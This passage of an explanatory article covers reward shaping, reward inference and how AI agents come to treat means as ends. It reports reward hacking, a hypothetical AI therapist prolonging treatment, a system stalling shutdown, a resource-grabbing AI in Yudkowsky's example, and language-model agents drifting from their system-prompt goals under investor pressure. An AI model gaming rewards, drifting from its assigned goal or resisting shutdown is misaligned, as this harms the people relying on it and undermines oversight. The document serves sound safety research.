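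F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The technique is called *potential-based reward shaping*. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, its main appeal is this guarantee, which covers the ranking of all policies, not just the best one.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run. For a run of three steps, the discounted total is

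[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula, in which a run of *T* steps gains γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). The robot can't affect its starting state, *s*₀. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero because γᵀ does, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

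When runs can end, the potential must also be 0 in every final state. Suppose the robot could also leave the building from *start*, which ends the run with the lamp dark. The designer uses V as the potential but mistakenly gives this exit a potential of 1. Leaving then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = 0.09, while lighting the lamp earns a total of 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, so the robot leaves. With the exit's potential at 0, leaving earns −0.81 and the robot stays. Müller and Kudenko point out that the condition also applies to the state in which a time limit cuts off a training run.

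*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can each earn a positive extra reward, but the total extra reward is the same for every policy. This corrects an explanation people sometimes give of the theorem, that a robot earns no extra reward for going round in circles. If the lamp robot has a potential of −1 in every unfinished state, for instance, each step of waiting earns an extra −0.9 + 1 = 0.1, and waiting for ever earns 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Lighting the lamp on the third step earns the same extra reward, 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1, on top of the reward for the lamp, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

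The theorem also has a converse. *Robusta* (2021) restates it as follows: if no potential produces the extra rewards, then for some dynamics and original rewards, every policy that is best with the extra rewards is suboptimal without them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that this holds only for a designer who can assume nothing about the dynamics or the original rewards. A designer who knows the building may be able to use another kind of bonus safely. In this corridor, a plain bonus of 0.05 each time the robot takes the key does no harm, although a large enough bonus would.

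### Zero for every correct step

The values themselves make a natural potential. With Φ = V, the robot's rewards become:

| State | Correct step | Reward for it | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | take the key | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| *has key* | unlock the door | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| *door open* | press the switch | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |

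Müller and Kudenko state the general rule that, with this potential, the best actions earn exactly 0 and all others earn less. A robot that looks only one step ahead now takes the key, unlocks the door and presses the switch, as does one that plans to the end.

This robot knows its rewards in advance, but one that learns by trial and error has to discover them, and how quickly it does so depends on its initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, with the true values as the potential. Learners whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked much better, and starting slightly pessimistic worked better still.

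Shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged but doesn't guarantee that a learner finds it soon. What the lamp robot tries depends on its initial estimates. If they all start at −1 and the robot happens to wait in *start*, the result is −0.081 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.981. That is better than −1, so the robot keeps waiting until a random move makes it try something else. If the estimates start at 1, even taking the key gives only 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot tries every other action before taking the key again.

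### Reward or estimate?

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a program can behave in exactly the same way whether a number in it is a reward or an estimate, even while it is still learning.

He compared two programs that use *Q-learning*. Such a program stores an estimate, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the Q-value of the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. One program receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(*s*) for every action in state *s*.

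Suppose both lamp robots wait in *start*, with V as the potential. The robot with shaping rewards starts with estimates of 0, so its error is −0.081 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.081. The other starts with a stored estimate of 0.81 and gets no shaping reward, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. Both make the same correction, and Wiewiora proved by induction that they continue to do so as long as they have the same experiences. The second robot's estimates remain higher by Φ(*s*), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learning programs choose by comparing the actions available in a state, so the two robots choose each action with the same probability.

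Müller and Kudenko report that the equivalence fails when the potential changes over time, although the best policy stays the same. With a fixed potential, a designer can write the key's 0.9 into the robot's reward or into its initial value estimates, and somebody who watched all of its training couldn't tell which the designer had done.

### Three robots in the corridor

Three versions of the lamp robot behave identically, taking the key, unlocking the door and pressing the switch. The first plans to the end and gets a reward only for the lamp. The second also plans to the end, but gets the shaping rewards too. The third gets the shaping rewards but looks only one step ahead.

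The robot that plans to the end with the plain reward takes the key as a means to the lamp. If its model predicted no lit lamp at the end, the key would be worth nothing. The one-step robot predicts nothing beyond the key. It takes the key because doing so scores 0 and waiting scores −0.081, whatever the key leads to. By the definition used from the start, each step is a terminal goal for this program, although the designer worked out the scores with the lamp in mind. Behaviour in one environment therefore can't show which of a program's goals are terminal.

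Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much broader result. They had people in mind. An AI that is supposed to learn what someone wants from what they do has to allow for mistakes, so it must work out both the person's reward function and how well the person pursues it. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*, and write

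*p*(R) = π

where *p* is the planner, R the reward function and π the resulting policy. Even an observer who knows π perfectly learns nothing about R from it. For any reward function there is a planner that produces exactly this behaviour, namely one that ignores its reward function and always outputs π.

The paper describes three explanations that fit any behaviour at all. Applied to the lamp robot, they are:

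- The robot has no preferences, and its planner outputs "take key, unlock, press" whatever the reward.
- The robot looks one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for whatever action it in fact takes, and 0 for any other.
- The robot gets a reward of −1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the *lowest* reward.

The second explanation is close to the one-step robot above. It also uses the same trick as Dewey's proof that his observation-utility maximisers can imitate any agent.

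Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out, even though they look contrived. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program expresses the true explanation of the lamp robot, a full search for a lit lamp. A few more lines turn it into the second explanation: run the program, see which action comes out, and give that action a reward of 1. The contrived explanation can therefore never be much longer than the true one. It is about as easy to reverse both the goal and the search in the true explanation, which gives a robot whose goal is to avoid lit lamps and which is as bad as possible at doing so.

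Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The proof covers languages that can express the few extra lines briefly, which includes any ordinary programming language.

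People constantly judge each other's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible motive or a mistake, and that people could not have learned these from any amount of observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and think an AI would need some too.

### Changing the lock

An observer who can interfere with the robot can learn more than one who only watches. Suppose the caretaker changes the lock so that the key no longer opens it, and there is no other way in. Each robot's world-model records the change. Suppose also that each action uses 0.01 in battery charge, while waiting uses none.

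The robot that plans to the end with the plain reward now expects 0 from waiting and −0.01 from taking the key, so it leaves the key. The one-step robot still uses its old shaping rewards. It scores taking the key at −0.01 and waiting at −0.081, so it takes the key even though the key opens nothing.

The observer can get the same result without touching the door by falsely telling the robots that somebody has changed the lock. This version tests whether the key's score depends on a belief about what the key does. The one-step robot would pass the test if its program recalculated V, and the shaping rewards based on it, whenever the world-model changed. The potential would then be 0 everywhere, and the robot would leave the key alone. A stored number can therefore represent an instrumental value as long as the program keeps it up to date.

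The robot that plans to the end with the *old* shaping rewards also leaves the key. Waiting in *start* for ever gives a total of −0.081 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.81, while taking the key and then waiting gives −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.09 / 0.1) = −0.82. The totals differ by 0.01, as they do with the plain reward. *Calculus on MDPs* notes that the theorem behind this match holds whatever the dynamics are, so no change to the building can make the two robots that plan to the end behave differently from each other.

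But these two robots effectively have the same goals, because their totals for every complete run differ by the same constant, and the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. So a robot that seems to have separate rewards for the key, the door and the lamp can have the lamp as its only goal, as long as the extra rewards cancel and the planner looks far enough ahead to include the cancellation.

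Observing an agent in several environments helps when the observer knows something about its planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two earlier groups that reduced the ambiguity about an agent's reward by combining its behaviour in several tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if an agent always acts optimally, watching it under all possible dynamics removes the ambiguity that comes from having seen too few environments. But their reward functions depend only on a state and an action, while a shaping reward also depends on the next state, which is how it can leave optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics.

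An observer who knows nothing about the planner learns little even from testing the robot with the new lock. A one-step robot could have a separate entry for "the lock has changed" in its reward table, and it would then leave the key, as the other robots do. The test identified the one-step robot above only because its table was written for the old lock.

An observer can settle the matter for a small program by reading its code. The code shows how far ahead the planner searches, which numbers it adds up, and whether any line recalculates them when the world-model changes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out. A trained neural network is much harder to read.

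### When the designer's own reward works badly

So far the extra numbers have only helped the agent reach the designer's goal faster. Sorg and colleagues asked whether a designer should give an agent the designer's own goal at all. They distinguished the *objective reward*, by which the designer judges the agent, from the *internal reward*, which the agent tries to maximise. An agent with unlimited powers can use the objective reward as its internal reward. They conjectured that a limited agent often earns more objective reward if its internal reward is different.

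In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls turn the rows into three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird knows where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can't see a worm until it is on the same square. It plans far ahead, but its model assumes that its latest observation contains everything relevant, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has already checked.

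The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The internal reward that Sorg and colleagues tried was a weighted sum of an eating term and a novelty term. The eating term was 1 after a meal and 0 otherwise. The novelty term was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it rewarded the bird more for actions it hadn't taken there recently. A computer search for the weights that led to the most worms eaten gave 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty.

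Sorg and colleagues ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials:

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| moves at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| best internal reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| remembers which places it has checked | 0.1153 | about 23,060 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Judging by the set-up, it probably kept returning to an empty square. Its model predicts that an action will change nothing until the bird has tried it, so once the bird has found a worm, the only route to food in its model leads back to that spot. The next worm always appears somewhere else. The reward for novelty made the other bird move on to the next corridor, even though its model was just as bad at predicting where the food was.

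In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The internal reward helped at intermediate depths, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. The advantage vanished at a depth of eight, the furthest the bird ever needs to look in that grid, and at a depth of zero, where the bird doesn't plan and no reward can influence it. The piece count in chess is similarly useless to a program that can search to the end of the game.

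The novelty reward doesn't cancel over a run, so it is not potential-based shaping. Sorg and colleagues also point out that their foragers should never stop exploring, whereas shaping is meant to help a learner settle quickly on a fixed policy. The successful bird mostly maximises novelty, and the novelty reward would keep it moving through the corridors even if someone removed all the worms. Yet anyone who watched it eat nearly 15,000 worms would say that its goal was food.

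These foraging experiments use tiny worlds, and Sorg and colleagues chose the components of the internal rewards to suit each limitation. They also found the weights by simulating many agents in the environment itself, which *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* criticises for not scaling. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), the same three researchers replaced this search with a procedure that adjusts the internal reward during the agent's lifetime. Still, the blind bird result is hard to dismiss, because a reward that perfectly described the designer's goal left the bird with almost no food.

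### Keeping the layers apart

A designer who adds scores for intermediate steps doesn't have to blend them with the goal. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a game-playing program called EMPA that keeps them apart. It learns the rules of simple video games by playing them, including the conditions for winning and losing, and then plans by simulating the game. It scores each imagined state with a sum of three parts:

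V = goal reward + subgoal reward + goal-gradient reward

Suppose EMPA has learned that it wins a game when no diamonds are left. The *goal reward* is effectively infinite for a win, minus infinity for a loss, and 0 otherwise. The *subgoal reward* measures partial progress. By the paper's formula, it is 100 divided by the number of diamonds left, so it rises from 25 with four left to 33 with three, 50 with two and 100 with one. The *goal-gradient reward* increases as EMPA gets closer to the nearest diamond. With four diamonds left, each square nearer adds 1/16, or about 0.06. This is enough to guide the search between diamonds but small compared with the gain from picking one up.

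The parts also differ in when they can end a search. In every mode of planning, the program accepts a plan as soon as it finds one that leads to a win. When the game is changing too fast for long plans, it also accepts a plan that achieves a subgoal. It never accepts a plan merely because the plan gets it closer to a diamond. The program thus treats winning, achieving a subgoal and making progress differently, and a single finite number would blur these differences.

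EMPA gives winning an infinite score, so once its search finds a win, no amount of subgoal reward can make another plan score higher. This prevents the mistake of the robot that got 0.2 for holding the key and fetched it although the door was open. The lower layers affect EMPA's choice only until the search finds a win. They also depend on the learned rules, so if EMPA revises its idea of how to win, it derives new subgoals.

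Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games. On 79 of them, it completed levels between a tenth and ten times as efficiently as people did. The game Bait resembles the lamp robot's task because the player has to push boxes into holes to clear the way and reach a key that unlocks the exit. EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. DDQN, a standard learning program without a model of the game, needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never solved the rest. When Tsividis and colleagues removed EMPA's subgoal rewards or its goal gradients, it failed to solve even one level of some games. Like the chess program, it can't search far enough to do without intermediate scores.

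The infinite score has no effect on wins that the search doesn't reach. In its main planning mode, EMPA at first examines up to 1,000 imagined states before giving up, and it doubles this limit after repeated failures. In a variant of Bait, filling the wrong holes can make it impossible to clear away certain boxes. A subgoal can still lead EMPA into a dead end if the consequences lie outside the states it examines.

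EMPA also treats exploration as a goal in its own right, in the same top layer as winning. A search can end with a plan that makes two kinds of object touch for the first time, just as it can end with a winning plan. As a result, EMPA sometimes keeps looking for new ways to win when it already knows one, which people rarely do.

Several simplifications helped keep EMPA's layers separate. EMPA started with the identity of the object it controlled, and it received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. The only win or loss conditions it considered were that the number of objects of some type reaches zero. This makes partial progress easy to define, since having fewer diamonds is always closer to having none. A goal such as "the room is pleasant to read in" has no such count, so its designer would need another way to define partial progress.

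## How means come to be treated as ends

If the designer does mix scores for intermediate steps into the goal, even a small bonus can spoil the robot's behaviour. Suppose again that every action of the lamp robot works, that lighting the lamp earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. To encourage the robot to fetch the key, the designer adds a bonus *b* for every step that ends with the robot in the state *has key*.

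From *has key* the lamp is two steps away, so going on is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Staying for ever is worth

*b* + 0.9*b* + 0.81*b* + … = *b* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*b*

Any bonus above 0.09 therefore keeps the robot there forever. The planner still finds the route to the lamp and scores it at 0.9. But with a bonus of 0.1, waiting one step before going on scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and waiting scores higher at every later step too.

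A robot that discounts the future less is easier to trap. It stays whenever *b* is greater than γ(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01, a hundredth of the lamp's value, is enough.

Potential-based shaping also rewards the robot for getting the key, but its extra rewards add up to the same total for every policy. With the true values as the potential, the robot loses 0.09 for each step it waits with the key, which is exactly the amount that the bonus has to exceed. A reward for taking the key would be safer than a bonus for holding it, but only because this robot can't put the key back. If it could put the key back and take it again, a reward above 0.19 would make it do so forever.

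Both problems have occurred in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a program that learned to steer a bicycle and was rewarded for moving closer to a goal, but not for reaching it. The program circled the goal at varying distances. Another program, in a boat-racing game, drove in circles and hit the same intermediate targets repeatedly without completing a lap.

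### A small error with a large effect

In those cases the designers wrote the extra rewards by hand, and an observer could soon see what had gone wrong. Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when the error is slight. They study *conflation*, the error of treating the value of a means as if it were reward.

A policy's score is its average reward per step over an endless run. The value of a state *s*, written V\*(*s*), is the expected sum, from *s* onwards, of each step's reward minus the best possible average, if the agent follows the best policy.

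Let *r* be the true reward function and *r̂* the *proxy*, the reward function that the agent actually maximises. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree β, a number above 0 and at most 1, if for every state

*c* × *r̂*(*s*) + *k* = (1 − β) × *r*(*s*) + β × V\*(*s*)

for some positive number *c* and some constant *k*. These two only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect how it ranks policies. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function itself, and at β = 0.1 it is nine parts reward to one part value.

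Even a slight conflation of means and ends can do a lot of harm. A robot with such a proxy may not take the route that people would take, even though people value the intermediate states too. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has only three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal.

In a version with a lamp, the lamp goes out after one step and the caretaker then takes the key. The robot has to wait in the corridor, where it has a chance ε of getting the key back at each step. Carrying the key drains the battery, which incurs a penalty of 1 per step. The robot gets from holding the key to a lit lamp in a single step, which keeps the model to three states.

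| State | Reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the corridor | 0 | holding the key, with probability ε; otherwise the corridor | the corridor |
| holding the key | −1 | lamp lit | holding the key |
| lamp lit | *M* | the corridor | the corridor |

The best policy is always to move. One round then takes 1/ε steps in the corridor on average, one step with the key and one with the lamp lit, so the average reward is

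(*M* − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

A robot that gets the key and keeps it earns −1 at every step. No policy does worse, so Marklund and colleagues call this outcome severe misalignment.

Now let the lamp be worth 20 and let the chance of getting the key be 1 in 100. The proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives 1 for holding the key instead of −1. The table compares the two policies, and repeats the comparison for a building where the chance is 1 in 15:

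| Chance of getting the key | Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | go on to the lamp | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 | stay with the key | −1 | 1 |
| 1 in 15 | go on to the lamp | 19/17 ≈ 1.12 | 21/17 ≈ 1.24 |
| 1 in 15 | stay with the key | −1 | 1 |

In the first building, staying scores about five times as high as going on by the proxy, because the lamp adds 20 only once in 102 steps, while the key adds 1 at every step. In the second building, a round takes only 17 steps, so going on also scores best by the proxy, and the same error does no harm. The two policies score equally by the proxy when the chance is 1 in 19.

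By the paper's formulas, the degree of conflation is almost the same in both buildings, at about 0.10 in the first and 0.11 in the second. The harmless proxy is therefore slightly more conflated than the harmful one. But the threshold above which conflation makes the robot stay with the key is about 0.06 in the first building and about 0.13 in the second.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average, −1, if the terminal goal has a large enough reward and the agent leaves the common state rarely enough. The proof uses a chance of leaving below β/3 and a reward above 9/β². For a β of 0.1, that means a chance below 1 in 30 and a lamp worth more than 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a lamp worth 20 was enough in the first building.

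### What people's choices leave out

A designer can avoid writing a bonus for the key, but many now learn the reward function from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has an AI assistant and chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoyed vegetables more or disliked them and ate them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

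A common training method shows a person two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that the person adds up the rewards within each clip, and that the larger the difference between the totals, the more reliably the person picks the better clip:

P(first clip chosen) = σ(total of first clip − total of second clip), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The method then looks for the reward function that best fits the choices. But people also consider what is likely to follow a clip, so Marklund and colleagues use a model in which the person adds the value of the state where the clip ends.

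Suppose both clips start in the corridor, but the robot gets the key in only one of them. The caretaker doesn't value the key for itself, but he rates the state with the key 2 points higher because he expects a light to follow. Under the model, he picks the clip with the key with probability σ(2), or about 88%. The training program treats this probability as the result of rewards within the clips, so it assigns holding the key a reward 2 points higher than standing in the corridor.

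The second theorem shows that the conflation can be complete. It assumes that every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states, and that the data is unlimited. If people choose as the model describes, the learned reward function then equals their value function plus a constant.

The third theorem applies this to the three-state example, assuming that people estimate value accurately. The trained agent earns −1 whenever *M* exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when the chance ε is 1 in 100 and 1.08 when it is 1 in 15. A lamp worth 20 is far above both thresholds, so the building where the milder proxy was tolerable is no safer here than the other one. With a chance of 1 in 15 and the corridor set at 0, the learned reward for holding the key is about 16.8 per step, while always moving earns an average of 2.1.

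The caretaker knows how useful the key is and chooses correctly. The error comes from what the program assumes about his choices. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. This reduces the conflation, but the first theorem gives little reason to think a small amount is safe.

What people's answers measure also matters. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others on people who judge how good each *action* is compared with the best one available. If a program mistakes those judgements for rewards, the best policies stay the best. The judgements match the numbers that potential-based shaping gives when the potential is the true value. The same knowledge about the key is therefore harmless when it is used to grade actions, though it does harm as a reward for being in a state. Knox and others also found that agents did poorly when the learned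 numbers only approximated these grades, so in practice the grades have to be accurate.

### Where the trap is set

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflating means with ends. First, some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often. Second, some states that the agent can visit often have a high value but give a reward well below the average.

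In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. In the set-up that Marklund and colleagues describe, completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, another game from that experiment, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, earning reward from the learned function without catching the suspect.

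Two further examples are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients who wash their hands compulsively, and it learns its reward function from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. In real treatment, a patient first resists the urge for a minute or so, and later for longer. A cured patient leaves and the reward stops, so the therapist may get the most reward by having the patient resist for a minute again and again. In the second, people want a system to shut down, so they value each step towards shutdown. If the system is rewarded for these steps, it has a reason to keep taking them and never finish. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a system will stay on because it needs to be on to reach some other goal.

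Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning company would notice the therapist's behaviour and correct it, but they worry that the correction would cover one intermediate goal and leave the others. They also acknowledge that the first theorem covers only the three-state example, and that their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem to future work. The building with a chance of 1 in 15 has both of the properties they list, yet the robot with the milder proxy behaves perfectly well there. A designer can therefore use the properties to decide where to look for trouble, but whether it occurs depends on the numbers.

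### Subgoal stomp

In all these cases the planner works correctly, but the reward function is wrong. Errors can also arise inside a program that started with the right goal. Yudkowsky discussed both possibilities in *Creating Friendly AI* as *subgoal stomp*, in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve.

His main example is an AI that somebody asks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware, which kills everyone. This can happen if the proof is the AI's top goal. For the person who asks, the proof is a subgoal. They want someone to be able to read it, and they don't want everyone to die for it. The instruction leaves this out, and the AI has no other goal from which to infer it.

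GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* gives the example of a manager who pays her staff a bonus for every software bug they find and fix. The testers and engineers then work together to produce as many easy bugs as they can. The manager offered the bonus to improve the quality of the software, but the staff earn it without doing so. A reward can conflate means and ends to different degrees. The manager rewarded only her subgoal, whereas in Marklund and colleagues' example, giving a subgoal a small share of the reward is enough to cause the problem.

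The entry's other type is a fault in which a subgoal replaces a correct top goal. Its human example is someone who sets out to get rich to live better and, after years of hard work, cares only about money. In a program, the fault could lie in how the program updates its goals. Yudkowsky mentions delays in passing on a change, which leave subgoals active after the reason for them is gone. If the lamp robot crosses off "light the lamp" but the update never reaches "get the key", it might keep fetching keys even though the building is already lit.

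Habit can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time on many evenings over eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI answers "six-thirteen", because it has learned a shortcut of always giving "six" as the first digit. Yudkowsky proposes that a program record where each shortcut came from, so it can cancel the shortcut when the subgoal behind it lapses.

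A program can also violate its top goal without replacing it. The AI Yudkowsky describes might destroy the solar system because it didn't compute far enough ahead to see that people would die. He suggests that the program use simple warning signs, such as the total mass an action affects, to decide when to compute further.

Yudkowsky argues that mistakes of prediction and habit become rarer as an AI becomes more intelligent, and that many small ones would appear in the laboratory before a catastrophic one. This is plausible for errors that the AI has reason to correct, but greater intelligence does not protect against a wrong top goal or a conflated reward. A better planner would find the lamp robot's bonus sooner and hold on to the key more reliably, because its reward function scores those actions highly.

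### Goals that outlive their reasons

Yudkowsky considers it a malfunction when a system keeps pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone, but the AI researcher Pei Wang regards this as a normal result of intelligence. His program NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, works on the assumption that its knowledge and computing resources are never sufficient. It starts with goals that people give it and derives others from them.

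Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how derived goals can come to conflict with the goals they came from, which he calls *alienation*. NARS divides its limited time among many goals and chooses actions by weighing several of them together, so derived goals can outweigh the original ones. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) adds that such a system can't keep a complete record of how it derived its goals.

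Suppose the lamp robot works this way and has little memory. It derives "get the key" from "open the door", and gives the new goal a priority of its own. Later it deletes the note that connects the two goals, to make room for a map of the building. If the caretaker then props the door open, the robot still goes for the key, because it has kept the goal but no longer has a record of the reason for it. This happens even though nobody put the key into its reward function and no line of code is wrong.

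Wang accepts this alienation partly because he thinks it is unavoidable. A general-purpose system faces problems that exceed its knowledge and resources, so it can't foresee all the results of its actions. Except in very simple situations, nobody can guarantee that its derived goals will agree with the original ones. He also credits alienation with giving intelligent systems their autonomy, initiative and originality, and he points out that human nature grew out of animal nature and departed from it, which few people regret.

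He expects that a system like this will probably derive some dangerous goals, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. But he argues that it needn't pursue them at all costs, because it has other goals to consider. People also have goals that would be dangerous if nothing held them back. In his view, the solution for both machines and people is to let such goals form but keep them from becoming dominant.

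When someone posted extracts from the paper on LessWrong, one reader asked whether Wang meant that any practical method of deriving goals must produce contradictions, or that contradictions are desirable. Wang seems to hold a version of both views, which need separate arguments. The argument from limited resources shows that a program can't keep *every* derived goal in line with its origin, but it doesn't rule out doing so for a few important ones. Storing one link from each subgoal to its parent takes little memory, since a robot with a thousand subgoals needs only a thousand links. Checking whether each link still holds takes more time, but the program could save those checks for subgoals with serious consequences.

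GreaterWrong's entry uses the same evolutionary history as an example of subgoal stomp. Evolution shaped people's desires for food, status and knowledge because these desires helped their ancestors leave descendants, but people now pursue these things whether or not they have children. People may be glad of this, but an AI's designer is in evolution's position, since the AI could pursue its subgoals instead of the goal it was designed for.

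Competition among goals is a weak safeguard too. The lamp robot with the bonus of 0.1 weighed both of its goals at every step, but it still chose the key every time, even though the lamp kept its full reward of 1.

### Goal drift in language models

Some researchers have looked for signs that a means has become an end in *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a long task. They state the agent's goal in the *system prompt*, a text at the start of its instructions. They call it *goal drift* when the agent's behaviour departs from this goal as the task goes on.

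Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. In the experiment closest to the lamp robot's problem, they prompted the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but first to maximise profit, as a temporary step, until the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion. The agent had to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch. By then, more than 95% of its portfolio was in profitable, high-emission shares. The prompt included instructions to sell these in the second phase, which lasted ten trading quarters.

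Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of drift on a scale from 0 to 1. *Drift through action* compares the share of available money that the agent put into low-emission companies with the share it put into them in a run without the profit phase. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* measures how much more of the final portfolio was still invested in high-emission companies than in the comparison run.

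Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters, and it drifted very little through inaction. The other three models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, drifted more as the profit phase grew longer, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents generally did worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. Messages from investors who wanted more profit increased the drift.

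These agents at first seem to have adopted profit as an end. Arike and colleagues designed the experiment to find early signs of this, which they call *intrinsification*. To test what caused the drift, they replaced the record of the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was then much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions explains little of it. When they instead kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies.

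In this last test, agents had seen themselves answer every message with gibberish. An agent that copied this pattern could no longer use its trading tools and got the maximum drift score, but that score doesn't show that it had adopted gibberish as an end. The result suggests that the agents in the main experiment were mostly continuing a pattern, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

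The best evidence for replacement is the agents' own reports of their goals. At the end of the runs with investor pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. But an agent that continues the pattern of its earlier actions may also describe its goal to fit that pattern, and Arike and colleagues make no claims about the agents' internal states.

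Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models and found that most of them resisted pressure. When the goal was profit and messages urged the models to care about the environment, all except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps. But many of them drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

Another test swapped the means and the end, so the agent had to minimise emissions for a time and then maximise profit. GPT-4o mini managed the fund for the first 42 steps, and another model took over for the last 10. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money for profit, but they didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited. The drift score covers the whole portfolio, so an agent that invests all its new money correctly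 but leaves 60% of the fund in the old shares scores 0.6. That is a poor result for the fund, but an agent that had made low emissions its end would have put the new money into environmental shares too.

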